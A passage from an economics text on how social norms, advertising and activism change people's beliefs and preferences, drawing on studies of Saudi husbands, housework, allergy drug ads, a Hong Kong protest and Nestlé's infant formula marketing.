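People in a department may also behave alike even when b and c are both zero, because they share a manager or because similar people applied to work there. In the published version, Manski (1993) adds that researchers can infer nothing about the group's influence unless they already know who belongs to whose group. Some later economists were more hopeful. Cohen-Cole (2004), for example, argues that the problem disappears if people respond to several groups, because the average in their own group then no longer depends only on that group's characteristics.

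But even a researcher who knew that b was ½ would not know whether Marta's colleagues had changed her beliefs, her wants or the approval she expected. Manski (2000) points out in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* that many kinds of interaction can produce the same behaviour, and concludes that economists need experiments and data on people's preferences and expectations.

### What Saudi husbands thought other men believed

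For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh in 2017, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in the room. The men answered anonymously on their phones whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others had agreed. The closest guess in each session won a $20 gift card.

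Privately, 87 per cent of the men agreed, but their average guess of the share who agreed was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent guessed too low. A larger national survey gave similar results, with 82 per cent in favour and 92 per cent underestimating support. To check whether some men might have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, the researchers asked half the national sample only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal his view on any one of them. Comparing these totals with those for a list without the statement about women gave an estimate of 80 per cent support.

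In Riyadh, a randomly chosen half of the men then saw the true level of agreement in their session. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service for women. The researchers telephoned the men three to five months later and analysed data from 381 of them.

| | Control group | Informed group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% | 0.017 |
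| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% | 0.001 |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% | 0.006 |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% | 0.235 |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% | 0.008 |

From the correction, the men learned what other men thought, and so how much disapproval to expect, which belongs to a-hat. They learned nothing about what a job would involve or pay. Suppose a husband values his wife's having a job at 3, and loses 1 for every 10 per cent of his neighbours who disapprove. If he thinks 37 per cent disapprove, he expects to lose 3.7 and doesn't sign her up. When he learns that only 13 per cent do, he expects to lose 1.3 and signs her up. What he values and what he expects from the job itself have not changed. If enough husbands overestimate disapproval, few wives will work, and this may seem to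 confirm that other men object.

The information might have raised sign-ups in other ways. Men who learned that most others supported women's work could have concluded that more employers would hire their wives, but Bursztyn and colleagues found only a small and generally insignificant change in that belief. The men could also have changed their own minds about whether women should work. The researchers can't rule this out because they didn't ask for the men's opinions again, but the effect on sign-ups was about the same among men who had been in favour from the start. Among men who had underestimated other men's support or guessed it exactly, sign-ups rose from 21.4 to 33.5 per cent. Among those who had overestimated it, sign-ups fell from 30.9 to 28.2 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. This pattern suggests that expected disapproval mattered, though the difference between the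 two groups' responses was not statistically significant.

The later results are harder to interpret. The informed men still thought that more of their neighbours supported women's work (57 per cent, compared with 44 per cent in the control group), but more of their wives also had access to the job service. Either could have led to more applications. The experiment did not compare decisions that neighbours could see with ones they could not, because neighbours would eventually see that a wife had a job. A man may also think women should be allowed to work and still look down on a neighbour whose wife does, so the survey question imperfectly measures the disapproval a husband would face.

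In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a day of telephoning people from home and a day of interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Telling some of the women about the national survey raised the share who chose the malls from 18 per cent to about 33 per cent. Again, the information did not change the jobs on offer.

In another survey, men who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points for those who discussed it very often. Avoiding the subject may cause the mistake, but men who expect disapproval also have a reason to avoid it. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support. The patterns were markedly different for questions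 about how women's work affects the family, which concern its consequences rather than whether it should be allowed.

### Who does the housework

In Britain, women do most of the housework in about 72 per cent of couples where both partners are employees. They may like housework more than men do, or they may be following a norm. *Identifying Economic Utility and Social Norms in the Allocation of Housework* (Cavapozzi, Francesconi and Nicoletti, 2026) tries to separate these explanations by combining answers to questions about imaginary couples with data on real ones.

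In one survey, 1,245 people imagined living with a partner and rated their satisfaction with how the two shared the housework. The survey randomly varied each partner's share, working hours and relative pay, whether the couple had a child and whether they employed a cleaner. Both men and women preferred to share the housework equally when both partners worked similar hours. When one partner did more paid work, respondents preferred the other to do more at home. Women disliked unequal arrangements even more than men did, so a taste for housework seems unlikely to explain why women do most of it.

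Cavapozzi and colleagues then used these ratings to predict how satisfied real couples would be with each arrangement, and examined whether the attitudes of each partner's peers helped explain what the couple actually did. A woman's peers were defined as women of the same ethnicity born in the same period. An increase of one standard deviation in how egalitarian her peers were, equivalent to about 16 years of change between generations, reduced the chance that she did most of the housework by 2.8 percentage points. The attitudes of the man's peers had no detectable effect.

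The reflection problem is less serious here, because the study measures what peers think about men's and women's roles, and one couple's chores can hardly change the average opinion of a whole demographic group. But people in the same group may also have other things in common. To address this, Cavapozzi and colleagues compared groups by how many members' mothers had worked when those members were 14. This comparison assumes that the mothers' jobs affect today's housework only through attitudes. The result holds even if the jobs also have a direct effect, unless that effect accounts for about half of the relationship between the mothers' jobs and the housework.

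The study gives fairly good evidence that differences in men's and women's stated preferences do not explain the division of housework. Its evidence about what else influences the division is weaker. People may have absorbed norms that affect how they rate imaginary couples. Cavapozzi and colleagues found that ratings hardly varied with peers' attitudes, but that comparison would not reveal a norm that nearly everyone had absorbed.

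The study's measure of norms also includes beliefs. Two of its five statements are that a young child suffers if the mother works and that the family suffers if she works full-time, which are claims about f. The results were similar when the measure used only two statements about what husbands and wives should do. But a woman with egalitarian peers may still do less housework because she expects less criticism, because she has a different idea of what a good wife does, or because her peers have persuaded her that her family will be fine. The study, a discussion paper that may not have been peer reviewed, does not measure which of these reasons applies. A first test could compare chores that visitors notice, such as tidying the living room, with ones they don't, such as washing sheets. If women mainly fear other people's judgment, they should do a larger share of the chores that visitors notice.

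## How advertising changes what people expect from a product

Advertisers pay to change people's expectations, which friends and colleagues often do without meaning to. Economists before the twentieth century said very little about advertising. Bagwell (2003) explains in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* that their standard model assumed buyers had fixed preferences and perfect information, so buyers had no reason to respond to advertisements. Edward Chamberlin dropped both assumptions when he brought advertising into economic theory in 1933. He thought advertisements both told people about products and changed their wants.

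Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argued that economists could not defend rising production by pointing to unsatisfied wants if production itself created those wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith thought people came to want things partly by copying their neighbours and partly through advertising. A hungry man does not need an advertiser to tell him he needs food, so Galbraith concluded that the wants advertisers can create are not very urgent, and that a richer society may be no better off.

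Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that people learn nearly all their desires, apart from those for food, shelter and sex, by seeing what others enjoy. But he denied that this makes the desires unimportant. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, so Galbraith's argument would imply that literature is worthless too. Hayek also denied that any producer determines what people want, because each competes with all the others, and customers learn more from one another than from a single firm. He conceded that if producers could deliberately determine wants, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity.

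Hayek seems right that the origin of a desire does not settle how much it matters. But part of the disagreement comes from the word "want". In the terms used here, a desire for silk shirts or detergent is a derived preference. A man who reads in an advertisement that a detergent removes grease may start to want it, though he wanted clean shirts all along. Whether the advertisement helps him then depends mostly on whether the detergent removes grease.

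### The price of an outcome

Stigler and Becker quote Galbraith's claim that advertising creates desires, and argue that economists have no need of it. Berries are not food to someone who doesn't know whether they are poisonous, and she won't eat them to prevent scurvy unless she knows that they contain vitamin C. Her use of them can change with her knowledge, "real or fancied", while her tastes stay the same. In the simplest version of their model, a household gets

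Z = g(A)x

where x is the amount of the product, A is the advertising that reaches the household, and g is the amount of outcome that each unit of the product yields. More advertising raises g, but by less and less. If the product costs p, the shadow price of a unit of outcome is p/g.

Suppose a vitamin drink costs $10 a bottle and customers believe that each bottle brings one unit of health, so g = 1. If a campaign raises g to 1.25 and the price stays the same, a unit of health seems to cost only $8. If customers can get health from many other products at $10 a unit, the firm can instead charge $12.50 a bottle and still match them. Stigler and Becker say that the advertising makes the household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it is getting more from the product. Their equations are the same whether or not the belief is correct, because g stands for both what the household believes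 and what the drink does.

Suppose the customer values the first unit of health at $16 and each further unit at 20 cents less than the one before, and buys bottles until another no longer seems worth its price. Her net gain or loss is the value of the health she actually gets, minus what she pays.

| | Bottles bought | Units expected | Units received | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A bottle really yields 1 unit** | | | | |
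| Before the campaign, at $10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | $90.00 |
| After it, still at $10 | 32 | 40 | 32 | $89.60 |
| After it, at $12.50 | 24 | 30 | 24 | $26.40 |
| **A bottle really yields 1.25 units** | | | | |
| Before the campaign, at $10 | 30 | 30 | 37.5 | $159.38 |
| After it, still at $10 | 32 | 40 | 40 | $160.00 |
| After it, at $12.50 | 24 | 30 | 30 | $90.00 |

If the claim is false and the price stays at $10, she buys two extra bottles that are worth almost what she pays for them, and loses 40 cents. If the firm raises the price, she spends the same $300 as before and gets 24 units of health instead of 30. Her loss is then $63.60, nearly all of it because she pays $2.50 more for each bottle. (If the drink did nothing at all she would lose the whole $300, and with a product such as infant formula a false belief can cost more than money.)

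A true claim doesn't necessarily help her either. Before the campaign she was getting 37.5 units without knowing it. Once she and everyone else find out, the firm can charge for the extra health, which leaves her about $69 worse off. She buys the same number of bottles in both halves of the table, so nobody could tell from the firm's sales whether its advertisements were honest.

Stigler and Becker define a household's real income as its full income, including the value of its time, divided by an index of shadow prices. Taken literally, this definition implies that a household's real income rises whenever an advertiser deceives it, because the deception lowers the shadow price p/g.

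Stigler and Becker insist that their approach is more than a change of language. It leads them to the surprising prediction that firms have more reason to advertise when people have more ways of getting the same thing. A jeweller whose designs bring prestige, for example, competes with large cars, furs and elaborate parties. Suppose a firm makes 100 bottles, and its advertising convinces customers that these contain 125 units of health instead of 100. If many other products offer the same outcome, the price of a unit stays at $10 and the firm can charge $12.50 a bottle. A firm with fewer rivals would have to lower the price of a unit to sell all 125. With a demand elasticity of 2, a unit would sell for about $8.94 and a bottle for $11.18. With an elasticity of 1, a bottle would still sell for $10, and the firm would have wasted its money on advertising. Stigler and Becker add that the prediction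 could fail if competition also made it harder for a firm to set its product apart.

But this prediction comes from g multiplying x, and would hold even if g were not a belief. Suppose the campaign didn't change anyone's beliefs but made people care more about health, so that U(Z) became U(1.25Z). At each price, customers would buy as many bottles as they would if the campaign had changed their beliefs, and the firm would have the same reason to advertise.

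### Judging advertising when tastes change

If the campaign did change how much the customer cares about health, it is hard to say whether she is better or worse off, because the answer may depend on whether we judge by her old tastes or her new ones. Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman proposed in 1978 that economists compare the situations before and after a campaign using the same tastes, first the old and then the new. They argued that firms that raise prices when they advertise more will advertise too much by either set of tastes.

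Suppose a firm is considering spending another $100 on advertising. It would sell 20 more bottles at $3 above cost, which brings in $60, and could raise the price of the 400 bottles it already sells by 10 cents, which brings in $40. The firm just breaks even. But the $40 comes from its existing customers, so it is not a gain for the firm and its customers together. The people who buy the extra bottles value them at roughly what they pay, even by their new tastes, so they gain almost nothing. The firm and its customers together have spent $100 to gain $60. The result is worse by the new buyers' old tastes, since they would not have thought the bottles worth the price before the advertising.

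This method suits a campaign that changed tastes. If the campaign instead changed beliefs, a customer's rankings before and after it are both derived preferences, and one of them may rest on a mistake. If the advertisement was true, her later ranking is the better guide; if it was false, her earlier one is.

Gary Becker returned to advertising with Kevin Murphy in 1993 and took a different approach. According to Tuchman, Nair and Gardete's *Complementarities in Consumption and the Consumer Demand for Advertising* (2015), Becker and Murphy treat an advertisement as a good in its own right. It enters the utility function beside the product and complements it, as cream complements strawberries, so having more of one makes people value the other more. Neither tastes nor beliefs need to change. Bagwell gives the example of social prestige. A watch may impress other people only if they have seen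 the advertisements and know what it costs. A buyer who expects it to raise her standing is then right, because the advertising has changed f itself.

An advertisement can also make a person feel worse while making her buy more. Becker and Murphy's examples are fashion and fitness advertisements that invite unflattering comparisons. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is 10 if she sees no advertisement, and a gym membership would add 1 but cost her the equivalent of 2. She doesn't join. An advertisement full of athletes lowers her satisfaction to 7 but makes the membership worth 3, so she joins and ends at 8. She has made her best choice and is still worse off than she would be without the advertisement. This example is very close to Galbraith's story about the demons, and it requires no change in her utility function.

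Tuchman and colleagues are more optimistic because television viewers can skip advertisements they dislike, and so watch only those that make them better off. Their argument depends on people knowing in advance how an advertisement will make them feel, and it does not apply to advertisements they cannot skip, such as a billboard outside the window.

### What data could separate these accounts

Sales alone can't show whether an advertisement changed beliefs, changed tastes, or acted as a complement to the product. One approach is to compare its effect on people who have used the product and people who haven't. Someone who has eaten a yogurt every day for years has little to learn from a commercial about it. Commercials that affect only newcomers therefore probably work by providing information, while those that affect regular customers just as much probably work in some other way.

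Anand and Shachar (2011), in *Advertising, the matchmaker*, used another approach that does not require observing repeat purchases. They studied American television networks' advertisements for their own programmes. They had records of what individual viewers watched on four networks over five evenings in November 1995, when the networks broadcast 64 shows, and worked out which advertisements each viewer had seen.

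Suppose women like romantic dramas and men do not. An advertisement that only made a romantic drama more attractive would tend to raise its audience among both, while one that showed people what it was like would attract women and put men off. So if people who have seen more advertisements choose shows that suit them better, the advertisements must have given them information about the shows. Anand and Shachar found this pattern, after allowing for a direct effect of advertising on utility. They estimate that a single advertisement for a show that suited a viewer rather badly reduced the probability of watching it from 0.355 to 0.184. Seeing an advertisement also made viewers about 10 per cent less likely to miss the show that suited them best.

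Anand and Shachar could use viewers' choices to separate beliefs from wants because they knew what the shows were like and assumed that viewers' tastes for romance or action stayed fixed. Without that assumption, an advertisement that made women fonder of romance and men more averse to it could explain the same choices, though this is much harder to believe. The method is also designed to detect advertisements that bring beliefs closer to the truth. The seller of a vitamin drink has more room to mislead than a television network does, because a preview can hardly hide that a show is a romance, and viewers who feel misled can easily change the channel.

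Tuchman and colleagues looked for complementarity between advertisements and products, which should work in both directions. If watching an advertisement makes people value the product more, having more of the product should make them value the advertisement more. Their data covered over 100,000 purchases of a type of packaged household good and about 1.5 million household exposures to advertisements for it, including how much of each advertisement played on the household's screen.

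People who like a brand may both buy it and watch its commercials, which would look like complementarity even if neither affected the other. Tuchman and colleagues therefore used changes in price. A household that happened to find a low price would buy more, and they assumed that past prices affected whether it skipped the advertisements only through those purchases. They found that consuming more of the product led people to watch more of its advertising, which in turn led them to buy more. Advertising still affected experienced customers, even though the product had been on sale for years and no new brand had appeared, so they conclude that its main role in this market was not to inform.

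This is reasonable evidence against a simple account in which commercials tell people facts they did not know, but weaker evidence against any role for beliefs. Someone who has just bought six bottles may watch the commercial to reassure herself that she chose well, and her confidence in the brand may affect what she buys next. Her behaviour would still show complementarity in both directions, even though beliefs were involved. The study was also a working draft and covers only one product category.

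Bagwell reviewed decades of research and concluded that no single view of advertising is valid in all settings. The television previews and the household good fit this conclusion well, because people had something to learn about each week's programmes but very little to learn about a familiar product.

### From a product's features to what people value

Marketing researchers use interviews to learn which beliefs lie behind a purchase. Jonathan Gutman's means-end chain, set out in 1982, links a product's attributes to their consequences for the customer, and those consequences to her personal values. To find these links, an interviewer uses a technique called laddering, which means asking the customer what she likes about the product and then repeatedly asking why that matters to her.

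A woman might say she likes an electric bicycle because it has a motor. The motor lets her arrive without sweating, so she can cycle to work. Cycling is quicker than the bus, so she gets home sooner, which matters because she wants time with her children. Her wish to be with them is a want, and the steps before it belong to f-hat, much as a belief about flour connected Menger's grain to bread. An advertiser can try to change any of these steps, for example by claiming that the motor is stronger than its rivals', that colleagues look down on people who arrive sweating, or that the bus is slower than she thinks.

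A ladder lists links but gives little information about how firmly she believes each one, which the expectancy-value model requires. She may also have invented some of the links, since people who are asked "why?" five times in a row will usually find an answer, even if they thought of nothing like it in the shop.

Hanks, Smith and Tasnádi (2010) suggest in *Opportunity Knocks* that advertisements often work near the end of such a chain, by changing what people think is enough. In their model, a customer needs at least k units of some quality, perhaps to stay healthy or find a partner. Her utility is 1 if she reaches k and 0 otherwise. She can't observe how much quality each unit of the product contains, but considers every amount between 0 and 1 equally likely.

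Suppose she can afford two units. She can buy one unit from each of two brands, or two units of the same brand, which will be equal in quality to each other.

| Amount she thinks she needs | Chance of success with one of each | Chance with two of the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 25% |

Mixing brands protects a buyer against a bad one when she needs little, but when she needs a lot, mixing almost guarantees that she won't get enough, and she does better to gamble on one brand. A firm that convinces people that ordinary health or looks won't be enough can therefore change what they buy without changing their underlying want or making any claim about its own product.

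Hanks and colleagues looked for content of this kind in 370 television advertisements and found it in 83 per cent of food and drink advertisements for children and 71 per cent of advertisements for general audiences. These figures measure what advertisers chose to show and are not evidence that viewers changed their minds about how much they needed. A very wide range of images might also qualify, because the model counts health, survival and finding a mate as thresholds.

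### When a belief changes what a drug does

So far, each product has had a true yield that did not depend on what its buyers believed. This may not be true of medicines. Kamenica, Naclerio and Malani (2013), in *Advertisements impact the physiological efficacy of a branded drug*, tested whether commercials for an antihistamine could change its effect on the body.

Researchers recruited 340 people, half of whom tested positive for at least one common allergy, NEJM Journal Watch reports. They injected a little histamine under the skin of each person's forearm and measured the resulting welt, called a wheal, which appears even in people without allergies. Everyone then took a 10-milligram tablet they knew was Claritin and watched *Shakespeare in Love*. The researchers had added commercials to the film and randomly assigned people to see ads for either Claritin or its competitor Zyrtec. According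 to UChicago Medicine's *Advertising that makes your allergy meds work better*, the researchers repeated the injection halfway through the film and at the end, and each time asked people how effective they thought Claritin was.

*Do Negative DTC Ads Improve a Drug’s Efficacy viz-a-viz the Competition?*, a post on the marketing site Pharma Marketing Network, gives the size of the effect.

| Reduction in the wheal after taking Claritin | Saw Claritin commercials | Saw Zyrtec commercials |
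|---|---|---|
| People without allergies | 31% | 25% |
| People with allergies | 28% | 28% |

The beliefs followed the same pattern. Chicago Booth Review's *Itchy watery eyes try watching TV* (2013) reports that people without allergies gained much more confidence in Claritin if they had seen its commercials, while the opinions of people with allergies did not change significantly. The researchers think that allergy sufferers already knew from experience what the drug did. If so, the comparison between experienced and inexperienced customers suggests that these commercials worked by changing beliefs, whereas it was evidence against that explanation in the market that Tuchman and colleagues studied.

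Everyone saw commercials for one drug or the other, so the trial cannot show whether the Claritin commercials made Claritin work better or the Zyrtec ones made it work worse. The Zyrtec commercials may well have made it work worse, because they claimed that Zyrtec acted two hours faster. The difference also appeared two hours after the tablet but not after one. The result is more credible because two hours was the main measure in the trial's registry entry, which the website Syfrah (2011) reproduces, and because the technician who traced the wheals did not know which commercials a person had seen. But the outcomes in that entry do not mention dividing people by allergy, and the effect appeared in only one of the two groups, so I would not treat it as settled without a second trial.

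Other evidence that beliefs alter a drug's effects is mixed. The review *Influencing Side-Effects to Medicinal Treatments* describes an experiment by Colgan and colleagues in which people who watched a video correcting their beliefs about generic medicines later reported fewer side effects from ibuprofen than a control group (an average of 1.18 against 2.57), whether the tablets were branded or generic. In another experiment, by Faasse and colleagues, changing the label from branded to generic made no significant difference. Both experiments measured what people reported, which is easier to influence than the size of a wheal.

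If beliefs do have such effects, f depends partly on f-hat, and a correct belief is one that comes true when a person holds it. Suppose a tablet shrinks a wheal by r per cent for someone who expects it to shrink by e per cent, and

r = 20 + 0.2e

Someone who expects 50 per cent relief gets 30 per cent, so she is too optimistic, though her optimism has helped her. Someone who expects no relief gets 20 per cent, so she is too pessimistic. Although expectations affect relief, only an expectation of 25 per cent is correct, because each extra percentage point of expected relief adds less than a point of actual relief.

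A stronger effect can produce more than one. Suppose people who expect a reduction of at least 28 per cent relax, and get 31 per cent, while everyone else gets 25. Then a woman who expects 31 is right, and so is a woman who expects 25. Each could take the tablet for years and find her belief confirmed every time. (The trial does not show that Claritin works like this, since it did not ask people to predict the size of their wheals.)

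Now suppose a rival tablet at the same price gives 28 per cent relief whatever people expect. The woman who expects 31 per cent from the first tablet should buy it, and the woman who expects 25 should buy the rival. They want the same relief and neither is mistaken about what she will get, but their informed preferences differ. An advertiser who persuades the second woman that the first tablet will give her 31 per cent makes the claim true by persuading her.

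## How activists change beliefs about consequences

Activists, like advertisers, often try to change what people do by changing what they expect their actions to lead to. Many of their claims are about people the listener will never meet, and some are about what she could achieve only if others acted with her.

Suppose activists want Leila to stop buying a brand of shirt. They might tell her that the dye will irritate her skin, or that the workers who apply it breathe dangerous fumes. Let s be what a shirt brings Leila herself, o what it brings other people, and w the weight she gives to other people. She values buying a shirt at

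V(x) = s-hat(x) + w × o-hat(x)

The claim about her skin changes s-hat, and the claim about the fumes changes o-hat. The activists could also leave both beliefs alone and urge her to care more about factory workers. If they succeed, they raise w, which is part of U.

| What the activists change | s-hat | o-hat | w | Value of a shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | −4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Her belief about her skin | 1 | −4 | 0.5 | −1 |
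| Her belief about the workers | 5 | −12 | 0.5 | −1 |
| How much she cares about the workers | 5 | −4 | 1.5 | −1 |

Leila stops buying the shirts whichever message she hears. As with Ann and Ben's overtime, we could distinguish the cases by giving her accurate information. After reading a reliable report that the dye is harmless to skin and that the harm to workers is 4, she would buy the shirts again only if the activists had changed her beliefs. Greater concern for workers would probably also change what else she buys, unlike a belief about one factory's fumes.

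Activists' appeals often change both what people believe and what they care about. Leila may learn from a photograph of a sick worker that people are falling ill, and also come to care more about them. To separate these effects, a researcher could show some people the photograph and give others only the facts, but this may not fully separate them because the photograph might also make the facts easier to believe.

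### Whether joint action works

The example assumes that each shirt Leila buys leads the factory to make one more. If she thinks the factory will make just as many whatever she does, then o-hat is zero, and she can help the workers only by joining others to put pressure on the firm. Her decision then depends on whether she believes that joint action works. She values joining a boycott at

V(join) = p-hat × B + t

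where p-hat is the chance, as she sees it, that her joining makes the difference between success and failure, B is the value she puts on success, and t is the value of taking part whatever the result.

Suppose a small shop has ten regular customers, and will stop selling the brand if at least six of them boycott it. Leila values success at 20. Shopping elsewhere would cost her 3, but she would get 1 from acting alongside her neighbours, so t is −2. She makes the difference only if exactly five of the other nine customers join. If each of them joins with probability q, independently of the rest, the chance of this is

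p-hat = 126q⁵(1 − q)⁴

because there are 126 ways to choose five people from nine.

| Chance that each of the others joins | Chance of success if Leila joins | Chance that she makes the difference | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0% | 1.7% | −1.7 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 24.6% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.7% | −1.9 |

If an organiser convinces Leila that about half of her neighbours will join the boycott, she will join too. If he convinces her that nearly all of them will, she has a reason to leave it to them. Someone who then saw her in the shop might conclude that she didn't care about the workers, when she was confident that the boycott would succeed without her.

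The value of taking part can also change with the number of people involved. If Leila would be embarrassed to be the only customer left in the shop, t rises as more people join, and a forecast of high turnout could lead her to join after all. So we can't tell from the formula alone whether news of a large turnout will lead people to join or to stay at home.

### A protest in Hong Kong

Many economists who model protests have assumed that people are more willing to take part when they expect others to. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested this before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong on 1 July 2016.

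A week before the march, students at one university told the researchers whether they planned to go. They also guessed how many of the other students in the study planned to go and how many would actually go, with a small bonus for each accurate guess. About 17 per cent planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a randomly chosen two thirds of the students. Two weeks after the march, they asked everyone whether they had gone. In total, 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

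| | Share of students they expected at the march | Students who went |
|---|---|---|
| **Had guessed that fewer than 17% planned to go** | | |
| Not informed | 8.4% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Informed | 12.9% | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| **Had guessed that more than 17% planned to go** | | |
| Not informed | 28.3% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |
| Informed | 19.2% | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to go when they learned that more of their classmates planned to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did.

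Only 37 of the students went, so these percentages depend on very few people's decisions, and the fall among those who had guessed too low is only weakly significant. But a wish to please the researchers would not easily explain the result, because a student who took the figure as encouragement should have been more likely to go, or to claim to have gone, when it was higher than she expected. The researchers relied on students' own reports of attendance, but in a separate test students expressed about as much support for Hong Kong's independence when asked directly as when the researchers could not identify any individual's view. This suggests that they were willing to be open about a peaceful march.

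Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result, though their evidence for each is indirect. Students may have thought that the march would get the number of people it needed without them, which would lower p-hat. They also believed that the government was more likely to crack down violently on a larger protest, which would lower t. And going to a small march may be a better way for students to show their friends their commitment, so t could be higher when fewer people go.

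The Saudi husbands became more likely to act after a similar correction, but they had learned how much disapproval to expect. The students learned how much others planned to contribute, and some may have decided their own contribution mattered less.

Cantoni and colleagues do not expect the same result everywhere. Where a government punishes every protest, a larger crowd may be safer, and people may be more willing to join an uprising that will either topple the regime or fail. In Hong Kong, the organisers' estimates of attendance have consistently been higher than independent ones. If the organisers also exaggerate their forecasts, they may be keeping some supporters at home.

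The 17 per cent figure correctly reported how many students planned to go, but only 3 per cent went. Students who had guessed too low about plans were closer to the truth about attendance before they heard the figure than afterwards.

### Infant formula

Companies and activists have disagreed for half a century about what parents should expect from infant formula. When sales began to fall in rich countries in the 1960s, the companies looked for customers in poorer ones. *Mortality from Nestlé’s Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Anttila-Hughes, Fernald and colleagues, 2018) reports that the companies presented formula as scientific, modern, prestigious and, falsely, more nutritious than breast milk. Critics accused Nestlé, the largest of them, of giving hospitals free or cheap supplies, which saleswomen dressed as nurses often handed out. The first version of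 the paper notes that Nestlé has consistently denied marketing unethically. But Nestlé's annual report for 1969 welcomed the growing number of births in maternity hospitals, where mothers were easier to reach because medical staff could influence what they fed their babies.

A free supply of formula could also change a mother's actual needs. If her newborn drinks formula instead of breast milk, she may stop producing milk and then have to buy formula, even if she could have done without it before. Her later purchases would reflect a real need that the free supply had created.

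By the mid-1970s, activists were warning that mothers without clean water would mix infant formula with contaminated water, and that babies would lose the protection breast milk gives against disease. Michael Muller's pamphlet *The Baby Killer*, written for the charity War on Want, brought these charges to wide attention. In 1977 the Infant Formula Action Committee began an international boycott of Nestlé. Somebody in a rich country who gave up the company's coffee had to believe both that formula was harming other people's children and that enough lost sales would make Nestlé change, because giving up coffee did not directly protect any baby.

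The US Senate held hearings in 1978. The following year the World Health Organization and UNICEF brought governments, companies and activists together, which led to the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes in 1981. Nestlé agreed to follow the code in 1984, and the organisers suspended the boycott. Activists called for it again in 1988, after evidence emerged that the company was still giving clinics free and cheap formula. The boycott probably helped bring about Nestlé's promise, but the hearings and bad publicity came at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the lost sales mattered. Complaints about false claims have continued. *Monopolies like Nestlé Used COVID to Discredit Breast Milk* (Antúnez, 2026) reports on a study that accused Nestlé and other companies of using false information to promote formula in Mexico during the pandemic.

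The hypothetical case of two mothers, Amina and Rosa, shows how such campaigns affect the evidence about people's wants. Both want a healthy baby and time to earn money. Breastfeeding is worth 10 to each of them, all of it from the baby's health. Formula is worth 3 to each for the time it saves. Its health benefit to the baby is worth another 8 to Amina, who has clean water, but only 2 to Rosa, who does not. A company tells both women that formula is healthier than breast milk, and they come to expect its health benefit to be worth 11. Activists tell both that formula is dangerous, and they come to expect 2.

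| | Expected value of formula after the company's campaign | Expected value after the activists' campaign | Actual value of formula | Value of breastfeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 14 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Rosa | 14 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

After the company's campaign both women choose formula, and after the activists' campaign both breastfeed. Their wants were the same throughout, so neither set of choices is a neutral record of what they want. The company's false claim leads Amina to her informed preference but misleads Rosa. The activists are right about Rosa but wrong about Amina. If the activists had said that formula was dangerous without clean water, and both women had believed them, each would have made the choice that suited her. A researcher could not solve the problem by looking at what the women did before either campaign, because those choices would have depended on what relatives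 and neighbours had told them.

### How many infants died

Anttila-Hughes and colleagues used Nestlé's annual reports to work out when the company entered each country's formula market. They combined these dates with survey records of 2.6 million births in 38 countries, 18 of which Nestlé entered during the period they studied. They compared babies born to the same mother before and after Nestlé arrived, then compared that difference with the difference between siblings in the other 20 countries.

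In the latest version of the paper, from January 2025, they estimate that infant deaths rose by 19.4 per 1,000 births, or 27 per cent, in households with unclean water. In households with clean water, they estimate a rise of 3.6 per 1,000, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that contaminated water, rather than the loss of breast milk, was the main cause of the deaths. This seems likely, although for three of the six years their separate estimates for households with clean water were increases of 10 or 11 deaths per 1,000.

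To estimate the deaths in 1981, they multiplied the 53.8 million births in the poorer countries where Nestlé formula was available by the share of households with unclean water and by the increase in the death rate. This gave about 212,000 deaths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 114,000 to 310,000. They then assumed that deaths rose steadily from zero in 1960, joined their estimates for 1981, 2000 and 2015 with straight lines, and got a total of about 10.9 million deaths.

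The sibling comparison is valid only if nothing else raised infant deaths in households with unclean water just as Nestlé arrived. Some evidence supports this assumption. Nestlé's reports attribute its choice of countries to population and income and do not mention health, and infant mortality did not predict which countries it entered. The totals require further assumptions. Nestlé entered 12 of the 18 countries after 1981, so the researchers are applying an effect estimated largely from later years. They also apply it to every year in which Nestlé was present, although they measured it only for about five years after entry. The confidence interval does not account for these uncertainties. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues put the deaths in 1981 at about 66,000 in 2018, when they used a narrower definition of unclean water and a different statistical model. The estimate has since more than tripled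 and the paper has not been peer reviewed, so the figure needs to be treated with caution.

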